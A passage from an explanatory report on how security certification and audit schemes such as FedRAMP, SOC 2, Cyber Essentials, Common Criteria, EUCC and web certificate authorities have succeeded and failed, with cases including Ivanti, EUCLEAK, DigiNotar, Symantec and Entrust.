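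Those involved dispute much of this. Microsoft told ProPublica it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. Kratos said it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, said vendors paying assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. In a Microsoft statement, Lorimer (2026) wrote that the company stands behind the security of its authorised cloud services.

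The documents ProPublica reported on show that FedRAMP's own reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure, and that FedRAMP could in practice no longer reject products. ProPublica did not show that GCC High is insecure, and the Microsoft government service that Chinese hackers broke into in 2023 was a different, cheaper one. A reviewer who can reject a product only before anyone depends on it needs either a deadline or a ban on using the product during the review, and FedRAMP had neither.

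The Justice Department later learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers based in China had helped maintain its Microsoft systems. Microsoft conceded that its written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and is issuing authorisations at a record pace. The General Services Administration says FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. ProPublica points out that agencies often lack the staff to make that judgement, so they rely on the vendor's claims and on the assessor the vendor paid.

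The Justice Department can prosecute those who mislead the government about security. It has charged a former employee of the consultancy Accenture with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its outside assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture has not been charged.

### The allegations against Delve

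Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that was supposed to get customers through SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar assessments quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that the company produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and sent customers to audit firms that approved whatever they received (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

The allegations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by another compliance vendor, Captain Compliance, says an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions and test results already filled in. It also puts Delve's prices at $6,000 to $15,000 for a package, far below those of established auditors.

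Delve disputes the claims. It attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". Some customers have announced they are moving to competitors.

Auditors routinely reuse text, so templates could well explain why hundreds of reports share the same wording, but not why a test result was written before the test. Anyone with the drafts, the final reports and the auditors' working papers could check the dates. But SOC 2 reports are confidential, so customers who received one report at a time could not see a pattern across hundreds until a leak made the comparison possible.

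IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on the reports may be liable for flawed certifications. If the allegations are true, a company that bought a SOC 2 report to protect itself from liability may have passed false assurances to its own customers. Oliver, who had not verified the allegations, thinks in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that something like this was bound to happen once companies treated SOC 2 as a "checkbox exercise".

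### The case for short lists

The evidence on Cyber Essentials suggests that the scheme is more than paperwork, at least in that the controls it requires make a company safer. The five controls are firewalls, secure configuration, control over user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. They are meant to stop common internet attacks that use readily available tools, not a determined attacker with a particular target.

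Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, randomly selected 200 known software flaws and checked which ones applied to four small firms, including a finance company and a hotel business. Of the 137 that applied to at least one firm, the five controls would have fully dealt with 95, partly dealt with 40 and left two unaddressed. Nearly all the partial cases depended on a software vendor first releasing a fix. The study assumed that the firms applied the controls almost perfectly, so it measured how well the controls work when applied, not whether certified firms apply them.

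*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) analysed 45 real breaches. For each one, it drew a tree of the events that led to the damage and marked where a control could have stopped them. The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once an intruder was inside, companies often needed measures outside the five, such as backups and network monitoring. These judgements were made with hindsight about the clients of one security company, but they agree with the wider research. *A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024) ranked the measures that researchers had tested, placing a reduction in the number of systems exposed to attack first and fast updating second.

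A longer standard does not guarantee that a company has these basic controls in place. Pye Tait's survey included 53 organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. But companies have little obvious reason to understate their security in a survey, and ISO 27001 lets them choose their controls and limit what the certificate covers.

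According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, outside experts suggested many more controls, and the officials who designed the scheme asked whether each would make a tangible difference, knowing that every addition made the scheme harder and more expensive.

Short lists also allow rules that a company either clearly meets or clearly fails. Since April 2026, a company automatically fails Cyber Essentials if it does not turn on the second login check for every cloud service that offers one, even as a paid extra, or if it takes more than 14 days to install a high-risk security update (Heaton, 2026, *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright*). An assessor has much less room to be lenient about a 14-day limit than about whether a company "manages vulnerabilities appropriately".

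Someone still needs to check that a clear rule is followed. PCI DSS also had clear rules about exposed databases, and four scanning services ignored them. At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, the certification body mostly reviews what the company has written about itself. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis from the University of Strathclyde, examined every question about scope and controls in the basic scheme and every test in the Plus version, and concluded that neither version was suitable as independent assurance. It focused on large organisations, where testing a sample of machines may miss a great deal, but at a firm with eight laptops a tester can examine most of them.

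Few small firms have either certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* calculated that fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations were certified in early 2024. Muncaster's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (2026) reported a record 61,430 certificates, up 20% in a year. In November 2026 the government began offering small and medium-sized businesses a 75% discount, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). If officials gave some of these discounts by lottery and followed both winners and losers, they could find out how many attacks the certificate itself prevents.

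## 2009 to 2026: Narrower profiles, smartcards and expiring certificates

Governments that certify products also moved towards short, fixed lists of requirements. Two firewalls with EAL4 certificates might have passed quite different evaluations, because each vendor wrote its own security target. According to the equipment vendor Black Box, the US scheme, NIAP, stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels in 2013. Vendors instead had to use a protection profile that NIAP had approved for their kind of product.

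### One profile for each kind of product

NIAP requires "exact conformance", meaning the vendor can neither drop the profile's requirements nor add its own. The profiles also specify tests. Suppose a profile for login keypads requires a lockout after five wrong PINs. Under the older approach, each laboratory decided how to test that. A newer profile might tell the laboratory to enter five wrong PINs and then the right one, confirm that the keypad refuses it, and try the right one again after 15 minutes. Every laboratory would then run the same test on every keypad.

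NIAP's 2014 decision to drop broad evaluations of operating systems fits this approach. A large operating system has too many functions for a laboratory to test them all by a fixed procedure.

Other countries joined in through collaborative protection profiles, which began to appear in 2015. NIAP defines these as profiles that international technical communities develop and several national schemes approve. Ross Anderson explains in *Assurance and Sustainability* that the plan was to use a single profile for each class of product instead of a scale of levels, and to stop companies from using profiles against their competitors.

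The main argument for the reform is that it lets buyers compare products. In fiscal year 2023, NIAP had 52 profiles and completed 77 evaluations. An agency choosing between two routers could see whether both had met the same requirements. Fixed tests also make results easier to repeat and leave a lenient laboratory less room for discretion. They should make evaluations faster, because the laboratory no longer has to design its own tests.

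The main argument against it is that fixed tests find only the problems that the profile's writers thought of, and those writers often include vendors. NIAP says government customers specify the requirements and tests, but it also consults vendors. Anderson thinks that outside Europe, vendors have completely captured the system. They write profiles around what they can already do, for instance including the code that starts a device but leaving out most of its operating system. Japanese companies sell certified fax machines that do not encrypt faxes and simply behave as a fax machine should. Anderson is a long-standing critic and does not count how many profiles are weak, but these examples show that a whole industry can meet the same standard even if it isn't useful.

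Britain had pushed for collaborative profiles, but by 2017 its government had decided that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security, and GCHQ stopped issuing certificates in 2019. It no longer licenses laboratories, though British organisations can still use foreign certificates. A contact at GCHQ told Anderson that the agency gives each foreign certificate "precisely the weight it deserves".

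### A VPN that nobody tested as a VPN

Ivanti Connect Secure is a virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff an encrypted connection to their employer's network over the internet. NIAP certified it in February 2024, together with a companion product that controls which devices may join a network. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) describes what went wrong.

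Ivanti had the VPN tested against the general profile for network devices, not the one for VPNs, so the laboratory never examined the product's main function. Exact conformance did not prevent this, because the vendor still chose which profile to conform to. Ivanti's choice was unusual. More than 97% of the VPNs on NIAP's list had passed under a VPN profile and at least one other.

The timing was also bad:

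| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known flaws in the two products |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory completes its evaluation reports |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious flaws, which attackers exploit |
| 19 and 29 January | CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and then the NSA issue emergency directives |
| 6 February | The laboratory searches again and does limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed |
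| 8 February | Ivanti discloses a fifth flaw and starts to replace its earlier patches |
| 23 February | NIAP certifies both products |
| 14 May | The inspector general's staff alert NIAP |
| 30 July 2025 | Both products are still on NIAP's approved list |

NIAP's policy ruled out certifying a product with known vulnerabilities, but its officials did not have to check for new ones after the laboratory's last search. They told the auditors they had not known about the fifth flaw. NSA officials, who oversee NIAP, said NIAP had no policy allowing it to remove a certified product. The DoD Office of Inspector General cited a NIAP manual under which the director withdraws a certificate if the product clearly no longer meets the criteria. NIAP eventually removed the versions it had certified in 2024 but left newer versions, certified in June 2025, on the list.

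Attackers used the Ivanti flaws to break into two of CISA's systems. The auditors did not report that any agency had bought the products because of the certificate, so the case shows a risk to buyers rather than a measured loss.

NIAP has since changed several rules. According to the evaluation company atsec, the chosen profile must now cover a product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as the main purpose for which the vendor markets it. Laboratories must search CISA's website for known flaws, and NIAP agreed to do its own additional search before certifying a product. It also promised to publish, by February 2026, which of each product's features the laboratory had and had not tested.

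Under the new rules, a vulnerability keeps a product off the list mainly if it is "crucial". According to atsec, a vulnerability is crucial only if, among other conditions, the product uses the affected component in its evaluated configuration. Vendors can therefore still keep a flaw from counting by leaving the affected feature out of the evaluation, as GAO had reported in 2006.

### Why smartcards are often called the success

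Anderson is less dismissive of how Europe evaluates smartcards, the secure chips in bank cards and passports. SOG-IS, a committee of officials from European intelligence agencies, supervised these evaluations and, in his view, kept them honest for a while.

Smartcards are easier to examine than an operating system. Roche's *EUCLEAK* (2024) explains that makers of secure chips deliberately keep the hardware and software simple, which gives attackers less to work with and makes the chips easier to audit. Few laboratories evaluate smartcards, because the work requires specialised skills and equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires a laboratory to show that it can judge whether a product would resist skilled attackers before it evaluates smartcards at the highest levels.

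These laboratories share documents on methods of attack and on how to score them. The scores measure attack potential, which includes both the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it. With a shared scale, two laboratories that know of the same attack should reach similar conclusions about whether a chip must resist it. The officials update the documents as attackers improve. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) introduced a new version of the smartcard scoring guide. Vendors can continue to use a protection profile for PIN terminals after it becomes outdated, but a laboratory with an updated catalogue of attacks has to consider those that were unknown when the profile was written.

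Smartcard evaluators also divide the work through composite evaluation. A chip maker first obtains a certificate for the chip and often for the cryptographic software supplied with it. When another company builds passport software on that chip, its laboratory relies on the existing certificate, examines the new software and checks that the software follows the chip maker's guidance for using the chip. This saves a great deal of repeated work because dozens of products may use the same chip, but they will also share any flaw that the first laboratory missed.

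Strict requirements can also benefit vendors. Anderson reports that smartcard companies got laboratories to require makers of competing cryptographic products to isolate their development systems from outside networks. This is a serious burden for companies that write their software with cloud services. A start-up that wants to sell specialised cryptographic hardware may need several million euros and several years to get it certified.

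### Flaws in certified chips

Outside researchers have found serious flaws in chips that had passed these evaluations. All four flaws in the table could expose a private key, the secret number a device uses to prove its identity or sign a document. The affected products include trusted platform modules (TPMs), which protect keys inside computers.

| Flaw | Where it was | How an attacker could get the key |
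|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon's software for generating keys | Calculate it from the matching public key |
| Minerva (2019) | The signing function of several products, including the Athena IDProtect smartcard | Measure how long signatures take |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | The signing function of several TPMs, including one from STMicroelectronics | Measure how long signatures take |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | The signing function in Infineon's software | Open the device and record its electromagnetic signals |

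ROCA was the most dangerous in one respect, because an attacker did not need to touch the card. It also showed how hard it was to trace a flaw through composite products. In June 2017 an Austrian company sent EU governments a warning that named two affected products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library. Estonia's national identity card used a different chip with the same library, so the warning did not alert the Estonian government. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the card.

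In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) built a tool that traces references between certificates. It linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16, whereas searches on the official Common Criteria website returned at most 32. Even with the tool, someone starting from the Austrian warning would have needed the expertise to realise that the shared library was the problem.

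Minerva shows a different weakness of composite evaluation. The Athena card used a certified Atmel library that offered two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. Atmel's security target stated that the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. If so, the component matched its documentation, and the second evaluation missed that the card used it wrongly. Ware's task force had worried about this kind of boundary between parts.

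The STMicroelectronics chip studied in TPM-Fail had both a Common Criteria and a FIPS 140-2 certificate, so evaluators under two schemes had missed the leak. TPM-Fail identified one affected Common Criteria certificate. Janovsky and colleagues later found six that matched the vulnerable versions.

### How EUCLEAK survived about 80 evaluations

Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab demonstrated EUCLEAK on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug in to prove their identity when they log in to a website. To answer a login request, the device signs a message with a standard method called ECDSA. It picks a fresh secret number, k, and produces a signature made of two numbers, r and s, where

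s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + rd) mod N.

Here d is the private key, h is a short digest of the message, and N is a public constant. "Mod N" means that only the remainder after division by N counts, and k<sup>−1</sup> is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k in this arithmetic. An outsider can know everything in the equation except k and d. Multiplying both sides by k and rearranging gives

d = r<sup>−1</sup>(ks − h) mod N.

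Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key and make a working copy of the login credential.

The chip has to compute k<sup>−1</sup> for every signature, and in Infineon's software the steps of this calculation took different amounts of time for different numbers. The software first multiplied k by a random number, called a mask, to hide it. But the mask was short enough for Roche to recover the product from the chip's signals and then try every possible mask. Infineon's fix was to make the mask longer.

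Roche could not study the calculation directly on a YubiKey, which does not let its owner choose or read the private key. He instead bought a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip and loaded keys he knew. He also watched the card check signatures, a task that involves no secrets and that developers therefore tend to protect less. Once he understood the method, he moved to the YubiKey. He needed a few minutes of recordings and about a day of computing, which he thinks further engineering could cut to less than an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work by the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

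By Roche's count, chips with this weakness went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, and almost 30 smaller reviews of changes. The evaluators examined the TPMs at the second-highest of five levels of vulnerability analysis and all the other chips at the highest. They also had access to Infineon's source code, and Roche did not.

The 80 evaluations were not independent of one another. Janovsky and colleagues note that the laboratory that first certifies a product usually also re-evaluates it. If evaluators reused earlier conclusions about unchanged software, only a few people may ever have examined this calculation closely. A buyer who counts certificates could therefore greatly overestimate the scrutiny a shared component has received.

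The devices remain useful despite EUCLEAK. A thief needs the device, the skill to open it and, for many accounts, the owner's password. To avoid suspicion, the thief must also reseal the case and return it. Roche's project took two years, with long pauses. He advises people to keep using their YubiKeys because they still protect against fake login pages. But the highest level of evaluation is supposed to cover skilled attackers who have the chip, so the evaluators missed a flaw of the kind they were looking for.

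The simplicity that helps evaluators can also make a device impossible to repair. YubiKey owners cannot update the firmware, and Roche expects most other vulnerable chips to stay vulnerable until someone replaces them. Yubico switched to its own cryptographic software in May 2024, but the change protects only new devices.

### What 5,356 certificates reveal

Janovsky and colleagues studied how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable, which a few famous flaws cannot show. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software extracted details such as product names and security requirements from more than 10,000 documents, then compared each product's name, vendor and version with the entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89%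 were correct.

They found at least one published vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%. This is probably an underestimate, because the software could match only 13% of certificates to any product in the database, and the database does not include every flaw. On the other hand, the matching did not show whether a flaw was in the part of the product that the laboratory had examined. Vendors sometimes define that part to their own advantage. For example, the evaluation of one network camera assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the camera's local network.

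About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product had been certified. The other 41% were already public, but the vendor may have fixed them in the certified version, and the public documents usually do not make this clear. The 41% figure therefore does not prove that laboratories passed products with known flaws. The most common types of flaw were similar to those in open-source software, which generally goes through no such evaluation.

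The researchers also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02). Its correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities. Average severity had a slightly stronger correlation (−0.34) with the depth of the laboratory's own vulnerability analysis.

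More rigorous evaluation may therefore prevent some of the worst flaws. But vendors may also seek high levels mostly for simple products, whose flaws would have been milder anyway. The study did not separate these explanations.

The data also cannot confirm the good reputation of smartcards. The researchers found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates, and left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis. They believe the number is low because the industry does not usually report its flaws to the public database, not because the chips are better.

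### Patching a certified product

A vendor that changes a certified product can use a procedure called assurance continuity, which resembles the Ratings Maintenance Phase of the Orange Book. The vendor writes an impact analysis explaining what it changed and why the certificate should still apply. If the certifying body agrees that the change is minor, it adds a maintenance report to the certificate. After a major change, the laboratory must re-evaluate the affected parts.

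Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance reports for products in which someone had found a vulnerability after certification. One vendor kept a vulnerable feature and updated the manual to make sure customers left it switched off. Three years after certification, another vendor fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product but gave their reasons only in the confidential impact analysis. Janovsky and colleagues want certifying bodies to publish these analyses and to explain why a certificate ended. They found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year but usually could not tell why.

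Evaluation takes months and many vendors release patches every month, so customers still have to choose between the certified version and the patched one, as users of Windows NT did. Anderson thinks the Common Criteria and FIPS 140 can't handle such frequent patching, and that the payment industry's standards are the only available ones that can.

The problem is acute for vendors of cryptographic modules, because a FIPS 140 certificate applies to specific versions. Certification can take a year, part of which may be spent waiting for NIST's reviewers, and a vendor that patches monthly could release a dozen newer versions in that time. FIPS 140 certificates also expire, normally after five years. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a "historical" list, however recently it had issued them. Such a deadline pushes vendors towards the newer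 standard, although modules do not become less secure on that date.

### Europe's rules on patches and withdrawal

The European Union has replaced the separate national schemes of the SOG-IS countries with a single scheme, the EUCC. It is based on the Common Criteria but requires certifying bodies and vendors to do more after a product has passed.

The 2025 amendment defines a minor change as one that does not harm the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a major change as one that might. A change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability counts as major and should lead to a re-evaluation. This is reasonable because a hurried repair can introduce new flaws, but it also sends the most urgent patches through the slower procedure. Infineon, for example, had a working fix for EUCLEAK by July 2024, but when NinjaLab published the flaw that September, the fix had not yet passed a Common Criteria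 evaluation, as far as NinjaLab knew.

The EUCC may offer a solution. The regulation's annex on assurance continuity, which Lexaris reprints, allows a certificate to cover the vendor's process for managing patches. The laboratory examines that process in advance, and the vendor can then follow it to apply patches. This resembles certifying an organisation, because buyers rely partly on how the vendor works, not only on tests of one version.

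Certificates last at most five years, and the certifying body should consider a product's life cycle when setting the period. The body can also reassess a product that has not changed, because attackers have improved. If the product passes, the body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

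The European Commission also addressed some older complaints about the Common Criteria. Graydon and Kelly had objected that evaluators did not have to question a vendor's choice of assurance level. Under the EUCC, the certifying body should check that the level suits the risk of the product's intended use. Vendors cannot certify their own products, and officials from other countries' certifying bodies review any body that issues certificates at the highest level. Since the 2025 amendment, ENISA must also publish the security target for every certificate, so buyers can see what the vendor asked the laboratory to examine.

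A vendor that learns of a possible vulnerability in a certified product must analyse its impact. If attackers could exploit it, the vendor reports this to the certifying body, which informs the national authority. If a product shows signs of no longer complying, its certificate may be suspended. The vendor must then notify its customers, and ENISA publishes the suspension. Under such a rule, buyers of the Ivanti VPN could have received a warning while NIAP was still deciding whether it had the power to remove the product.

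This system still depends heavily on vendors to report flaws that could make them lose their certificates. With enough staff, national authorities could catch vendors that don't report them, because they can run their own investigations and use information from other sources.

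## 2011 to 2026: Website certificate authorities and public logs

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, also have reason to keep quiet about their failures. Browser makers now depend less on these companies' honesty, because almost every certificate issued for a public website appears in a log that anyone can search.

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor on the same network. The bank's server sends a website certificate, a small file that links the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Every browser has a built-in list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, so users rarely know which authority vouched for a site. The certificate does not show that the business behind the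 site is honest, and a fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can also get one.

According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), there were hundreds of authorities worldwide. Any of them could issue a certificate for any domain, so an attacker who wanted to impersonate Google only had to break into the weakest one.

### The yearly audits

Browser makers require every authority to pass an audit each year. Most audits follow either WebTrust, which accountants' institutes in North America developed, or the standards of ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. The authority chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for SOC 2 reports.

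WebTrust audits also resemble SOC 2 in method. In an *Independent Auditor Report* (2018) on the Dutch government's own certificate authority, the auditor gave an opinion on management's assertion that the authority met the requirements. The next year's audit, according to KPMG's *Independent Auditor Report* (2019), included testing selected transactions and checking whether the authority's controls worked. Such sampling can show that staff usually follow the rules, but it can easily miss a few false certificates among thousands.

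### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and the government's online services. In November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system met ETSI's requirements. The certification was for three years, subject to yearly checks. The last audit report was from March 2011.

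On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers. The intruder reached the network of the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, for domains including those of Google, Skype and the CIA.

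DigiNotar had a daily check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the check had stopped working. DigiNotar found the first false certificates when the check ran again on 19 July. It revoked those it could find and believed it had contained the break-in. It did not tell Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, or the Dutch government, although its government contract required it to report serious incidents. The security firm that regularly tested and audited DigiNotar reported on 27 July that the intruder had controlled two of the issuing servers. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight.

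One certificate that DigiNotar had missed was valid for any Google address. In August an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 Google users, almost all in Iran. Browsers could check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate had been revoked, but the server returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of.

The attack was discovered because Google had programmed Chrome to accept certificates for Google's own sites only from certain authorities. Chrome blocked the false certificate, and on 28 August a Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. Most other websites had no such protection.

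Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explained that DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, that nobody could tell how many false certificates existed, and that attackers were already using them. Comodo, another authority, also issued false certificates after a break-in that year, but it told Mozilla immediately and stayed on the list. This difference in treatment gave authorities a reason to report their failures.

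At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued under the government's programme, but it dropped the exemption when the government no longer believed those certificates were safe. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), written for the state audit service, reported that the government also persuaded Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands by a week. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

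### What the auditors had not caught

DigiNotar's issuing servers were in a physically well-protected room, but staff could reach them over the office management network. Prins (2011) found in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that one weak password gave access to all of these servers. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection, and the software on the public web servers was out of date. A short technical inspection could have found several of these problems.

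Dirkx found that government supervisors had relied heavily on the auditors without paying much attention to how deep the audits went. Some audits dealt mainly with management procedures, and auditors never arrived unannounced. In a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2012), the interior minister promised more attention to the computer systems themselves and site visits by regulators. The minister did not want the government to take over the audits completely, because this could drive scarce expertise out of private companies.

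None of this proves that PricewaterhouseCoopers did its job badly. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a discussion Schultze (2011) started on Mozilla's security forum, one participant pointed out that the standard might have allowed such weaknesses, or DigiNotar might have hidden them. Outsiders could not tell from a one-page audit statement, so Schultze suggested requiring more of the underlying documents. Another participant proposed that Mozilla suspend an auditor for six months the first time a client was compromised after passing an audit, for a year the second time, and for life the third. That would give auditors a strong reason to be thorough, but it would also punish a careful auditor whose client later let its security deteriorate.

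### How Certificate Transparency works

Google engineers developed a different remedy, Certificate Transparency, which makes certificates public so that people outside the authority can spot false ones. It usually works as follows:

1. Before issuing a website certificate, the authority sends its contents to several public logs. Google, Cloudflare and some of the authorities run these logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. This promise is a signed certificate timestamp.
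3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks that the certificate has timestamps from enough approved logs. If not, it blocks the connection.
5. Domain owners, security companies and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

Chrome and Apple's Safari began to require this for all new public website certificates in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2025.

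The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The log's software calculates a short digital fingerprint of every entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. The operator signs and publishes it, and it would change if anyone altered an old entry. To prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one, the operator has to supply only about 30 intermediate fingerprints, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

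A dishonest log operator could still break its promise to add a certificate, or show different versions of the log to different people. Browsers normally accept a timestamp without waiting to see the entry. Chrome therefore requires timestamps from logs run by at least two operators, and outsiders compare the published fingerprints to catch an operator that cheats.

If this system had been in place in 2011, Chrome would have blocked the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless it had been logged. If the intruder had logged it on 10 July, Google could have seen it about a day later, more than three weeks before the mass interception began. A small shop would have been less safe, because its owner might not watch the logs.

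### Removing Symantec

Symantec was one of the largest authorities and owned the VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands. In 2015, Google discovered from the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. At the time, Chrome required logging only for certificates with extra identity checks. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

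In January 2017 a post on a public security forum listed more questionable certificates, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. Böck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (2017) reported that the domain owners had not requested them. Google concluded that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) put the number of improperly issued certificates at more than 30,000, whereas Symantec admitted to 127. The larger figure is best read as a count of certificates whose checks Google could no longer trust, since many may have gone to the right owners.

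Removing Symantec overnight would have broken a large number of legitimate websites. After months of public debate, Google settled on a gradual removal, which it announced in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome stopped trusting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. In spring 2018 it also stopped trusting those issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the most at risk. Symantec had not been required to log most of these. Chrome stopped trusting the rest that October, 21 months after the forum post, whereas DigiNotar had been removed within days.

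### Removing Entrust

In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google's Chrome team faulted Entrust for six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Browser makers did not accuse Entrust of letting an attacker obtain false certificates.

Much of the evidence came from Entrust itself. When an authority breaks the rules, browser makers expect it to publish an incident report that explains what went wrong and how it will prevent a repeat. Anyone can question the explanation or check whether the authority has made the same promise before. AI developers could publish similar reports. The rules for certificate authorities also give them between 24 hours and five days to revoke most kinds of faulty certificate. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* blames the removal partly on "extremely delayed revocations", though Sectigo competes with Entrust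 and stood to gain its customers.

Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had no security implications, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. That may be true of the individual mistakes, but an authority that is slow to revoke certificates after a harmless error could also be slow after a break-in. Browser makers would rather learn that from the harmless error. Visa, by contrast, removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies only after thieves had collected card data.

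Google also used the logs to make the removal less disruptive. Chrome continued to trust Entrust certificates with log timestamps up to 11 November 2024, so websites didn't have to replace them until they expired. An authority can write a false date on a certificate, but it can't backdate timestamps in logs that other companies run. Apple and Mozilla set cut-off dates later that month, according to DigiCert, another competitor.

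### Shorter lifetimes

Website certificates also expire much sooner than they used to. The authorities and browser makers set common rules through an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum lifetime from 39 months to 825 days. Such a change needed two-thirds of the authorities' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes. Authorities voted down a further cut in 2019, but Apple imposed its own 398-day limit the next year, and authorities had to comply if they wanted their certificates to work on iPhones.

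The next reduction had broad support. Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, set out a plan to reach 47 days in stages, and Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, recorded 25 of 30 authorities in favour. Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* gives the dates:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
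| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

A certificate expires even if nobody has noticed a problem with it, while revocation works only if someone finds the bad certificate and the browser receives notice of it. Short lifetimes would also speed up removals like Entrust's. A certificate issued on the last permitted day in November 2024 could remain valid until December 2025, but with a 47-day limit it would have expired before the end of 2024.

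Frequent renewal is practical because software can check within seconds that an applicant controls a domain, whereas a laboratory could not re-evaluate a PIN terminal eight times a year. Authorities can currently reuse a domain check for months, but by 2029 they will be able to reuse it for only ten days.

One authority that abstained, TWCA, agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but thought the last step, from 100 days to 47, was too drastic. In a statement reprinted in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, it argued that nobody could show users how much risk this step would remove. It also feared that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption.

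### Who holds the power

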